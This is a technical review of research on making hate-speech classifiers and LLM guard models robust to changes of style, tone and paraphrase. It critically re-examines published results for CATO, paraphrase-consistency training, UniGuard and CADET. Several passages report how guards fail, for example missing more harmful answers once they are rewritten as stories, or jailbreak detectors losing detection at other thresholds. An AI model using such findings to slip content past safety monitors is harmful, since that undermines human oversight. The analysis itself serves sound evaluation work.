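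Although politeness no longer predicts the label overall, a classifier that can recognise a rewrite can infer that the original contained swearing, and 80% of those posts are toxic. BERT can learn signs of rewriting, since its accuracy fell to 17.3% in a version of Wan and colleagues' test that targeted general signs of rewriting by a language model. CATO is vulnerable to this because it keeps the original whenever the writer is already the right one. SheepDog is less vulnerable because every article gets both a sober and a lurid rewrite, whatever its original tone.

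Another possible solution is to rewrite twice, a correction that Reber and colleagues developed for measuring reward models. In one experiment, they tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects the score a reward model gives it, which it presumably does not. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, corrected the typos along the way, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew with the number of typos, while the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero.

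Reber and colleagues found the same advantage when they measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. The method is also affordable, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o. A training set could be built the same way, by replacing each original with a rewrite of its rewrite, so that every text has been through the language model. They did not test this, because they wanted to measure models, not train them.

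Rewriting twice cancels only errors that are equally likely in both directions. Some of the errors that matter most in moderation are probably more likely in one direction. Making a hateful post polite may remove some of the hate, while making a harmless post crude may add an insult. If the polite rewrites of 24 of the 80 toxic posts with swearing were harmless, the 100 polite posts labelled toxic would include 24 wrong labels, and the classifier would learn to flag harmless polite posts.

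Sometimes no good rewrite exists. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite toxic texts without the toxicity, and concluded that not every toxic text can be reworded this way without changing its meaning. This is less of a problem when training a classifier, because the rewrite should stay hateful and change only in tone. However, a slur can be part of both the tone and the meaning.

Language models also refuse some requests. The researchers chose GPT-4o mini because it refused less often than GPT-4o, and discarded the texts it still would not rewrite. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), nine models refused between 3% and 32% of requests to remove the toxicity from hate speech. If a model refused to make polite versions of 32% of the 80 toxic posts with swearing, about 26 rewrites would be missing. Only 43% of the polite posts in the enlarged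 set would then be toxic, compared with 50% of those with swearing. The missing rewrites may also be of the most extreme posts, where they would help the classifier most.

A second model can catch some of these errors. In *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025), which studies how executives' tone affects financial analysts, another instance of the rewriting model scores each original and its rewrite for qualities such as confidence and sentiment, and flags invented figures. However, a copy of the same model may miss the same errors as the rewriter. *UNMASK* uses a different model as the judge. When the judge rejects a rewrite, the rewriter receives the reason and a list of all its failed attempts, then tries again until the judge accepts a rewrite or it reaches a limit.

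## Training for consistent scores across paraphrases

Training on rewrites normally requires a correct label for every original text. In November 2025, Pinneri and Louizos published a method for training guard models that needs no labels. The guard scores several paraphrases of one chatbot answer, and training moves the scores towards a shared target. The method reduced some kinds of inconsistency in the six guards they tested. But consistent scores can still be wrong, and the paper's main measure overstates the improvement.

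### How style shifts a guard's errors

A guard model estimates the probability that a text is safe, and developers use this safety score to decide whether to block the text, pass it or send it to a human reviewer (Pham, Vu and colleagues, *UniGuard*, 2026).

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how style affects the errors of four such models. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless chatbot answers and had a language model rewrite them as lists, news reports and stories. People labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and agreed with those labels for at least 99% of the answers in each style. Lists made little difference or slightly improved accuracy. Stories had the largest effect:

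| Guard | Harmful answers missed (of 50): original | As a story | Harmless answers flagged (of 50): original | As a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

Three of the guards became more lenient and Llama Guard became slightly stricter, so no single correction for stories would suit them all. The samples are small, and Llama Guard's change amounts to four answers. Llama Guard's answers depend more on how blunt the wording is. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of harmful requests in their bluntest form and 15% in their softest.

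One cause is the way developers build training data. They often have a safety-trained chatbot, which mostly refuses, write the harmless answers to dangerous questions and an unrestricted one write the harmful answers. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled harmless. The phrasing of a refusal therefore predicts the label. A classifier trained on such data may then rate a chatbot that discusses a delicate subject harmlessly as less safe than one that flatly refuses. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) suggests this as one reason why Llama Guard sometimes flagged more of its system's answers, and also reports other safety measures.

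Even refusals get inconsistent scores. Pinneri and Louizos tested Llama Guard 3 8B on refusals written by people, so errors in a language model's rewriting cannot explain the results. On a scale from 0 to 1, "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" had an average safety score of 0.96 across prompts, but after at least one prompt its score differed by 0.98 from that of a standard refusal. The sentence is harmless whatever the user asked, and guards of this kind have instructions to judge only the answer.

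Changing the threshold for flagging a text doesn't solve the problem. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five guards, which are classifiers that detect prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. At their default thresholds, the guards flagged between 5% and 92% of paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts. Punjabi then used paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt, and false positive rates moved to between 11% and 23%. But the guards then detected only 10% to 42% of the harmful prompts, down from 36% to 100%. Four of the five detected only 10% to 14%, about the rate at which guards flagged harmless prompts.

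### Making and filtering the paraphrases

Pinneri and Louizos had already described the problem in a workshop paper, *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, which offered a way to measure it but no remedy. Their training method has five steps:

1. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, answers prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about toxic language, and paraphrases each answer several times.
2. The same model judges whether each paraphrase means the same as the original, and the researchers discard those it rejects.
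3. The guard scores each set of paraphrases, and the researchers select sets for training, partly by how much the scores vary.
4. A formula turns the scores in a set into one target.
5. Training adjusts a small number of added weights to bring each score closer to the target.

With pᵢ as the safety score of paraphrase i, p̂ as the target and n as the number of paraphrases, the loss is

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|

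Logit pairing adds a penalty on score differences between swapped words to an ordinary prediction loss. Here the consistency term is the entire loss, so training depends entirely on the paraphrases and the target.

The instruction to Qwen to preserve the "original meaning and tone" limits how much the paraphrases vary in style. The check on meaning is also weaker than the paper's main text suggests. The researchers tested Qwen on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, and 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning by those ratings. The main text gives a precision above 90%, but at this standard of similarity, Qwen reached that level only when the researchers counted just its most confident answers, which identified fewer than 7% of the pairs that were close in meaning.

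Qwen's precision was probably higher on the paraphrases than on the test pairs, since only about a quarter of the test pairs were close in meaning. If 80% of the paraphrases were good and Qwen had the same error rates on its own paraphrases as on the test pairs, about 96% of those it accepted would be good.

Some published examples do change the meaning. One pair is "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country." Llama Guard scored the first 0.50 and the second 0.02. The first could describe a court order, while the second is a familiar insult, so a large difference seems right. After training, the scores were 0.19 and 0.06. A coarser paraphrase can also deserve a different score, because Granite Guardian, another guard in the experiment, is supposed to detect profanity as well as violence and bias, according to *Granite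 Guardian* (2025).

### Five scores and three targets

Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases the safety scores 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80 and 0.95 (invented numbers), and flags anything below 0.5. The simplest target is the mean, 0.53, but training towards it teaches the guard to pass all five, although it originally flagged three. Training towards the median, 0.40, teaches it to flag all five.

The method that Pinneri and Louizos recommend first converts the scores to logits, which are −1.39, −0.85, −0.41, 1.39 and 2.94. It then computes Bowley's skewness, a measure of whether the middle half of the values is lopsided:

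(Q₁ + Q₃ − 2 × median) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles, here −0.85 and 1.39. The result is 0.60, and a positive value means the longer tail is on the high side, so the guard scores a few paraphrases as much safer than the rest. The target in this case is the 25th percentile, which is −0.85 as a logit and 0.30 as a score.

The target is the 75th percentile if the scores have a longer tail on the low side, and the 40th percentile if they are roughly symmetric.

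This rule is "conservative", as the paper calls it, only in some cases. In the mirror image of the example, the scores are 0.05, 0.20, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The guard would learn to flag the answer if trained on the mean, 0.47, but to pass it if trained on the skew-aware target, 0.70. If the answer is harmful and the guard scored it as harmful in only two of the five versions, training on the skew-aware target would remove those two correct decisions.

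### Why agreement is not enough

A guard that gives every text the same score has a loss of zero. The algorithm recalculates the target from the guard's own scores as they change, so nothing in the loss ties the target to the correct answer.

Pinneri and Louizos trained a smaller and a larger version of each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma with each target. To check whether the guards still worked, they measured accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot answers with human safety labels. The table gives the relative change in accuracy and, for answers that originally scored between 0.25 and 0.75, the label flip rate after training.

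| Target | Larger guards: flip rate | Accuracy | Smaller guards: flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.8% | −0.7% | 3.2% | −1.3% |
| Median | 30.6% | −0.6% | 12.0% | −1.5% |
| Skew-aware | 28.7% | +2.8% | 31.7% | +2.4% |

The mean produced the most consistent guards, but it lowered accuracy. Pinneri and Louizos found that it pushed safety scores upwards, until some guards no longer gave any original answer a score of 0.25 or less. These guards were consistent partly because they were moving towards calling everything safe. At least one of the smaller guards seems to have failed differently, since it also stopped giving any answer a score of 0.75 or more.

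The accuracy gains with the skew-aware target are harder to explain. Pinneri and Louizos take them as evidence that the guards had learned to represent meaning better. But the rule often sets targets below the middle of the scores, which could make a guard stricter, and strictness alone can make a lenient guard more accurate. In one of their examples, Llama Guard gave a score of 0.94 to a sentence claiming that computer science is too hard for women to bother with, and 0.90 to its paraphrase. After training, the scores were 0.44 and 0.40. The guard was already consistent before training, and training changed its decision. A useful comparison would be the untrained guard with a higher threshold, but the paper does not include it.

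### Results for the six guards

For their main results, the researchers sorted the original answers into three bins by the guard's score: confidently unsafe (up to 0.25), ambiguous, and confidently safe (0.75 or more). They then averaged the three bins' label flip rates. The table shows this average before and after skew-aware training. The next two columns give flip rates for answers on either side of the 0.5 threshold, and the last gives accuracy on BeaverTails. All figures are percentages.

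| Guard | Average flip rate | Flips, rated unsafe | Flips, rated safe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5 → 24.7 | 59.1 → 50.0 | 0.5 → 1.6 | 72.5 → 74.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9 → 18.2 | 79.5 → 36.8 | 1.3 → 2.9 | 68.7 → 72.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 65.4 | 1.5 → 2.3 | 80.8 → 82.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4 → 15.2 | 67.4 → 46.8 | 4.3 → 3.6 | 79.9 → 79.8 |
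| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8 → 15.7 | 59.4 → 35.7 | 1.1 → 1.8 | 47.7 → 49.1 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0 → 6.5 | 63.6 → 33.8 | 0.8 → 3.6 | 48.0 → 49.1 |

The average flip rate fell for every guard, by 59% overall. Accuracy rose for five of the six guards, and the average gain across all six was 1.6 percentage points (the paper's figure of about 2.5% is relative). ShieldGemma's decisions were still wrong slightly more than half the time.

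The average gives each bin equal weight, however few answers it contains. If Llama Guard 3 8B had rated 20 answers confidently unsafe, 30 ambiguous and 1,950 confidently safe (invented counts), its flip rates in the three bins would mean that about 40 of the 2,000 answers flipped, or 2%, compared with the published average of 44.5%. The paper gives no counts, but the bins were probably very unequal. Granite Guardian 8B's flip rate of 0.06% for confidently safe answers is possible only with more than 1,500 such answers, while its 60% for confidently unsafe answers could come from as few as five. The paper's arithmetic is also slightly off, because the three rates given for the trained Llama Guard 3 8B average 27.8%, not 24.7%.

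Another experiment in the same paper exposes a more serious weakness. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant. With a constant of 5, a score of 0.20 becomes 0.43 and 0.80 becomes 0.57. No score crosses 0.5, so no decision changes and the same answers still flip. Yet temperature scaling cut ShieldGemma 9B's average flip rate from 29.8% to 1.1%, a far larger drop than robustness training achieved. The rate fell only because answers moved between bins.

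Dividing the answers at 0.5 avoids this problem. With this split, all six guards had fewer flips on answers rated unsafe, but five had more flips on answers rated safe. Whether those five became more consistent overall depends on the share of answers they rated unsafe. Total flips rose if that share was below about 10% for Llama Guard 3 8B, or 3% for ShieldGemma 9B, assuming that training did not change the share.

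The effect on calibration was also mixed. A guard is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.26 to 0.18 for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the 1B version. For Granite Guardian, which started out much better calibrated, it rose from 0.09 to 0.13 for the 8B version and from 0.05 to 0.09 for the 2B version. Calibration matters when developers use the scores to decide which texts a person should review.

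### Pirates, lawyers and Shakespeare

Pinneri and Louizos also tested the guards on answers rewritten in four styles that were absent from training: Shakespearean English, legal jargon, an overly dramatic tone and pirate talk. They conclude that the improvement carries over to new styles. The flip rates, again in per cent, support this only in part:

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
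|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.3 → 37.0 | 84.2 → 74.6 | 6.5 → 10.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 84.8 → 27.3 | 91.3 → 82.3 | 13.3 → 17.0 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 20.0 → 16.7 | 68.9 → 72.0 | 18.9 → 26.9 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 27.3 → 16.7 | 88.1 → 78.4 | 49.4 → 30.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 42.3 → 18.2 | 84.4 → 56.0 | 9.7 → 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 54.5 → 25.0 | 90.7 → 56.3 | 11.5 → 10.2 |

Both ShieldGemma models and the smaller Granite Guardian improved in every bin, but both Llama Guard models became less consistent on answers they had confidently rated safe. The larger Granite Guardian became less consistent in two of the three bins, and even its unweighted average rose from 35.9% to 38.5%.

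The increases for safe answers matter because safe answers are probably much more common than unsafe ones. If the answers really are safe, each flip is a false alarm about a harmless text in an unusual style, such as the speech of a character in a game. But some may be harmful answers that the guard had missed and now catches in one of the versions. The test set has no correct labels, so the flip rates don't show which flips are false alarms.

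The flip rates also depend on how many versions of each answer were tested, since a single changed decision counts as a flip. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of changing the decision, the flip rate would be 5% with one rewrite and 19% with four. The rates for unseen styles are therefore comparable with those for ordinary paraphrases only if both tests used similar numbers of versions.

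Training can also bring scores closer together without removing a flip. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a statement against displaying the Mexican flag in the United States a score of 0.21 and its pirate version 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44. The gap shrank from 0.64 to 0.12, but the guard still flagged one version and passed the other. Before training it flagged the plain statement and passed the pirate version, and afterward it did the reverse.

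### Adding labels to the consistency loss

One way to stop scores from drifting is to keep human judgements in the loss. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this for reward models. Their loss for an answer y with human score s and paraphrase ỹ is

(R(y) − s)² + α(R(y) − R(ỹ))²

where R is the reward model's score and α, usually 10, sets the weight of consistency. A model that gave every answer the same score would do badly on the first term.

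Wu and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, meaning how often it preferred the better of two answers, before and after changes such as paraphrases, typos and altered formatting. Training for consistent scores narrowed the gap between the two figures in all four categories of questions. Accuracy on the altered answers rose in three of them, for example from 78.3% to 82.6% for ordinary chat. On safety questions it fell from 75.3% to 73.1%, and the gap narrowed only because accuracy on the unaltered answers fell more, from 84.6% to 78.9%. Wu and colleagues suggest this may be because the training data contained no examples specifically about safety.

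UniGuard, the system of Pham and colleagues, uses safety labels directly. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in several formats, such as a single message, a long conversation or a log of an AI agent's actions. The training loss has three parts:

- an ordinary prediction loss on each version;
- a contrastive loss, which makes the guard's internal representations of the same case similar and those of different cases dissimilar;
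- a calibration loss, which compares the guard's confidence in one version with the average probability it gives the correct label in the others.

The calibration loss penalises overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, because a human reviewer can still catch a mistake the guard makes with low confidence. Unlike the skew-aware target, it also penalises mistakes that are consistent across paraphrases. If the guard gives the wrong label with high confidence for every version of a case, the average probability of the correct label is low, so its confidence counts as excessive.

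Pham and colleagues trained a guard with 600 million parameters this way. Its F1 rose by an average of 45 points on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or safety rules, and fell by only 0.35 points on ordinary messages and answers. Much of the gain may come simply from training on agent logs and long conversations, since the original guard's developers had built it for messages and answers. Because the benchmarks vary format and safety rules, they don't show whether the same loss would make a guard less sensitive to tone or dialect.

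## Separating style from intent inside the model

Disentanglement works on the list of numbers with which a model represents a text, whereas rewrites, edits and paraphrases all work on the text itself or on the final score. It aims to divide this list into parts that each stand for one factor, such as the writer's intent or the style, and to give the classifier only the part for intent. Between 2023 and 2026, a group at Arizona State University built four hate speech detectors from this idea and the causal reasoning behind it: PEACE, CATCH, HATE-WATCH and CADET, of which only CADET has a separate part for style.

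### Stable cues and separable targets

In *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) looked for properties of hateful text that stay the same across platforms. They chose sentiment and aggression, citing psychological research that links aggression to hatred. They call both "causal cues", although the paper has no causal graph and does not test whether either has a causal effect.

PEACE contains two fixed RoBERTa models, one trained to classify sentiment and the other aggression. It takes the attention weights from the last layer of each, which determine how much each word contributes to that model's summary of the text, and a small network merges them into one weight per word. Each merged weight multiplies that word's representation in a third RoBERTa model, which learns to detect hate. But according to the paper's equations, the final classifier reads the representation of only one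 summary token, so the sentiment and aggression cues can affect its decision only through the single number that multiplies that representation.

Aggression is partly a matter of tone, so PEACE uses style as evidence instead of removing it. On Facebook comments, it made more errors with offensive ones, which tend to be indirect, than with calls for violence.

*Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2024) presents CATCH, a system with a causal graph. In the graph, the platform influences which group a post attacks. This target and a "causal" part together produce the text, but only the causal part determines whether the post is hateful. A classifier that ignores the target should therefore work on platforms where people attack different groups.

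CATCH is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few random variables and learns to rebuild the input from them. It works as follows:

1. RoBERTa turns the post into a vector.
2. One network converts the vector into the mean and variance of a normal distribution, from which CATCH draws the causal part.
3. Another network assigns the post to a target category, such as race or religion, and learns to do so from human labels.
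4. BART, a text generator, tries to reconstruct the post from the two parts.
5. The hate classifier receives only the causal part.

The assumption that the target doesn't affect the label is doubtful, because changing the group named in a stereotype can change the label.

HATE-WATCH (Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues, 2024, *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement*) uses the same graph but needs no target labels. A network guesses each post's category, and a contrastive loss pulls posts with the same guess together and pushes posts with different guesses at least a set distance apart. Wrong guesses could reinforce themselves, so the loss uses only posts whose guess has a confidence of at least 0.95. Confidence is defined as 1 − H/log C, where C is the number of categories and H is the entropy of the guess, a measure of its uncertainty. Nothing forces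 the groups to correspond to targets, so they could equally be topics or writing habits, and the paper does not compare them with real targets.

The table gives average macro F1, calculated from the results in each paper. HateBERT is a version of BERT with extra training on posts from banned Reddit communities. The three papers use different data, so scores in different rows can't be compared directly.

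| System | New platform: system | New platform: HateBERT | Training platform: system | Training platform: HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEACE | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| CATCH | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| HATE-WATCH | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

All three gained a modest five or six points over HateBERT on new platforms and lost between one and eight on the platform they were trained on. GPT-4, with a few examples from each platform in its prompt, averaged 0.65 on the CATCH data, about the same as CATCH.

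The HATE-WATCH paper reports an overall average of 0.66 for its own system, 0.65 for PEACE and 0.18 for CATCH. The CATCH average includes zeros for 12 platform combinations on which it could not run because it needs target labels. On the four combinations where it could run, CATCH averaged 0.71 and HATE-WATCH 0.69, so doing without the labels lowered the average only slightly. With target labels from GPT-4, which misidentified 15–20% of targets, the average on these four was 0.65. With no guidance about targets, it was 0.57.

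### CADET's causal graph

CADET, the system that Zhao and colleagues presented at the Web Conference in 2026, adds style and the writer's motivation to the graph. The arrows are:

- from context to motivation, target, style and label;
- from motivation, target and style to the post;
- from motivation to the label.

Context, which covers a platform's rules, its users and current events, is an unobserved confounder. For example, strict moderation may push users towards indirect language and also change what the platform counts as hate, so style and label become associated although neither causes the other. Motivation is supposed to be what makes a post hateful, whatever its style or target.

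This graph has no arrow from the post to the label, so it leaves out any effect of swearing on the annotators' judgement. It also includes the writer's motivation, which nobody observes. One of CADET's four datasets, the dynamically generated one, consists of posts that trained annotators wrote to fool a classifier. The hateful posts in it do not express the writers' own hatred, so "motivation" can only mean what a reader would infer from the text.

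The training also conflicts with the graph. Context affects motivation in the graph, so an accurate motivation factor would contain some information about context, yet CADET trains this factor to contain none. In a workshop version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues resolve this by adding a "true" motivation that context does not affect, but they leave the model's equations unchanged.

### Four factors and their losses

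CADET uses RoBERTa to turn a post into a vector, from which small networks derive four factors:

| Factor | Form | What trains it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 768 numbers | Hate label |
| Target | One of the dataset's target groups | Target label |
| Style | Explicit or implicit | Style label |
| Context | 256 numbers | No label |

CADET samples the two numerical factors from normal distributions, as in CATCH. For target and style, it adds random noise to each category's score and then makes a softened choice of the highest, so that training can adjust the scores gradually. A KL divergence loss keeps the distributions of all the factors close to standard ones.

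CADET next merges the context with each of the other factors and then tries to make the context unrecoverable from the result. Three networks, called discriminators, try to reconstruct the context numbers z_u from motivation, target and style. The adversarial loss is the sum of their squared errors:

L_adv = Σᵢ ‖ẑ_u⁽ⁱ⁾ − z_u‖²

Training makes the discriminators better at detecting the context but reverses the gradient they pass back to the rest of the model, so the model learns to make the context harder for them to detect.

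The orthogonality loss is meant to keep the four factors distinct. Small networks project each factor into a shared 128-dimensional space, and the loss sums the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of projections, with more weight on pairs that include context. The squared cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors along the same line.

For the reconstruction loss, BART rebuilds the post from the sum of all four factors. This discourages the model from discarding information, though BART also receives the preceding words of the real post during training, which makes the task easier.

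None of these losses reliably removes style from the motivation factor, the hate classifier's only input. The discriminators detect context, not style. The orthogonality loss can be satisfied without separating the information in the factors, because the projections are learned too. If one network wrote motivation into the first 32 of the 128 dimensions and another wrote style into the next 32, the two projections would always be at right angles, even if both factors contained the same information. The reconstruction loss requires style to be preserved somewhere, but that could be in the motivation factor.

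CADET appears to use a separate model for each dataset, so in three of the four cases the context factor has no differences between platforms to learn from. Two of those datasets come entirely from Twitter, and the third was written for research.

### Flipping the style

The part of CADET closest to the counterfactual methods in earlier sections changes the style factor from explicit to implicit, or the reverse, and leaves the other three as they are. No one has to write a second version of the post. A consistency loss then compares the classifier's outputs:

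L_cf = ‖C(z_m) − C(z_m^cf)‖²

Here C is the hate classifier, z_m the motivation factor and z_m^cf the motivation factor after the flip. But the flip copies the motivation factor unchanged, so the two terms are identical and the loss is zero whatever the model has learned. (Random noise inside the classifier could make it slightly larger than zero during training, but that would have nothing to do with style.)

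The consistency loss would be useful if CADET decoded the flipped factors into a post, re-encoded it, and compared the new motivation factor with the old one. Any style that had leaked into the motivation factor could then change the decision. The published equations include this step only in the cycle loss. A diagram in the workshop version shows an extra encoder and decoder in this part of the system, so the software may also use the step for the consistency loss.

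The cycle loss compares the original post with the result of flipping its style factor, decoding, encoding again, flipping the style back and decoding once more. It is meant to ensure that the flip preserves meaning. But a decoder that ignored the style factor would also pass, because flipping it would not change the output.

Zhao and colleagues write that, because style has only two values, CADET can generalise even from training data in a single style. But such data contains no examples of the other style, so the decoder cannot learn what it should sound like. This is why CATO, which rewrites a text in another writer's style, needs examples of that style.

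The released data, *Implicit-Explicit Hate Speech Corpus (IE-HSC)* (Zhao, Wan and colleagues, 2026), make the style label harder to interpret. They contain two versions of it. One records whether a post belongs to the explicit or the implicit part of its dataset. The other counts a post as explicit if the average of six Perspective scores, including those for profanity, threats and attacks on identity, is at least 0.4. For the dynamically generated data, the two versions are identical, so the style label never varies within a training set. In the other datasets, they often differ. Only 17.8% of the test posts in the explicit part of AbuseEval, a set of tweets, count as explicit by their Perspective scores. Attacks on identity are also much of what makes a post hateful, so a style factor trained on these scores would contain some of the intent it is meant to exclude.

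### From explicit to implicit hate and back

For the main test, Zhao and colleagues trained each detector on the explicit part of a dataset and tested it on the implicit part, then did the reverse. They used AbuseEval, the dynamically generated posts, the corpus from *Latent Hatred*, and IsHate, a collection from several platforms. They split the dynamically generated posts into those with overt slurs and those without.

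The table shows F1 for three of the detectors. For comparison, it also shows the hateful-class F1 from flagging every post, calculated from the share of hateful posts in the released test sets.

| Test set | Hateful posts | Flag everything | BERT | HATE-WATCH | CADET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trained on explicit, tested on implicit** | | | | | |
| IsHate | 67.4% | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
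| Latent Hatred | 35.5% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| AbuseEval | 14.0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Dynamically generated | 49.6% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| **Trained on implicit, tested on explicit** | | | | | |
| IsHate | 86.3% | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Latent Hatred | 70.8% | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| AbuseEval | 98.1% | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
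| Dynamically generated | 65.6% | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The results for implicit hate are the better evidence for CADET. On *Latent Hatred*, where only about a third of the posts were hateful, it had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.78. A program that flagged nearly every post could not reach that precision. CADET's average score of 0.815 is 16% above that of HATE-WATCH, the best of the other detectors. The paper reports a gain of 13%, which does not match its published scores. Compared with the best competitor on each dataset, CADET's gain is 7%.

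A program that flagged every post would do slightly better than CADET on two datasets and equally well on a third, AbuseEval. Flagging all 589 AbuseEval posts would give the same precision (0.98), recall (1.00) and F1 (0.99) as CADET. The paper's text gives this F1 as 0.90 and uses that number to calculate its stated average of 0.885. With the 0.99 from the results table, the average is 0.91.

The paper describes its scores as macro F1, but some of them cannot be. On implicit AbuseEval posts, BERT has a precision of 0.14, a recall of 1.00 and an F1 of 0.25, which are the hateful-class scores of a detector that flags everything. Other rows must use a different measure. The explicit AbuseEval test set has about 578 hateful posts and 11 harmless ones. At its reported recall of 0.69, HATE-WATCH would have caught about 399 of the hateful posts, so its precision for that class would be at least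 0.97 even if it had flagged all 11 harmless posts. Its reported precision is 0.71, which is presumably an average over both classes. The same calculation shows that the scores for PEACE, HateBERT and another detector, HateXplain, are not hateful-class scores either. On AbuseEval at least, CADET's 0.99 and HATE-WATCH's 0.70 are therefore probably different measures. A detector that flagged every post in the explicit set would have a macro F1 of only 0.50.

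Zhao and colleagues interpret BERT's errors as a sign that it relies on explicit wording. Class imbalance in the training data is a simpler explanation for some of them. In the explicit part of AbuseEval, 98.8% of the training posts are hateful and only about 28 are harmless, so a model could learn to flag everything regardless of slurs. When BERT trained on the implicit part, where 14.7% of posts are hateful, it missed more than half of the explicit hate. The researchers balanced the classes and gave the rarer class more weight when training CADET, but they do not mention doing so for the other detectors. This difference alone could account for part of CADET's lead. Class imbalance is a less convincing explanation on IsHate, where 67% of the implicit training posts are hateful and BERT still caught only 49% of the explicit hate.

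The two moderation models add little to the comparison. ShieldGemma 2B has the same precision, recall and F1 in both directions on three of the four datasets, although each direction uses different test posts. On explicit AbuseEval posts, its recall of 0.31 would imply a hateful-class precision of at least 0.94, but the paper reports 0.25. A precision of 0.25 is possible on the implicit posts, so somebody may have copied one set of results into both halves of the table. Llama Prompt Guard 2 has an F1 of at most 0.05 everywhere. Its developers built it to detect attempts to manipulate a chatbot, such as jailbreaks, rather than hate speech, so its low scores are not evidence of a flaw in the model or of CADET's strength.

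IsHate also provides fewer independent examples than its size suggests. *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages* (Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues, 2023) lists 29,116 posts, but the released files contain 62,022. The dataset has a field for messages produced by augmentation, which would explain the difference. The paper reports about 1,240 implicitly hateful posts in the original collection, but the released implicit test set alone contains about 6,500, so most of those test posts are probably variants of one another.

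### What removing each loss shows

The researchers also trained versions of CADET without some of the training losses. The full model's scores in this comparison match its scores on explicit AbuseEval posts, so the researchers apparently used that dataset for the test.

| Losses removed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Consistency | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
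| Adversarial | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Cycle | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Target | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Orthogonality | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction and KL divergence | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| All except hate label and KL divergence | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that every loss contributes and that the consistency loss matters most. If the consistency loss were always zero, removing it should have made no systematic difference, so the drop to 0.75 is some evidence that the software does more than implement the equations.

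But this test set cannot show whether any version of the model recognises hate. Since 98.1% of the posts are hateful, a program that flagged 61% of them at random would have a precision of about 0.98 and a recall of about 0.61, almost the same as CADET without the consistency loss. Precision is nearly the same in every row, so the differences in F1 mostly reflect how many posts each version flagged. The full model has the highest F1 because it flagged almost every post.

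The pattern also fits poorly with the idea that each loss helps. A version with only the hate-label loss and KL divergence scored 0.89, higher than the versions that removed just one of the consistency, adversarial, reconstruction or cycle losses. Ablations on implicit posts, where the classes are more evenly balanced, would be more informative.

### The 375 rewritten tweets

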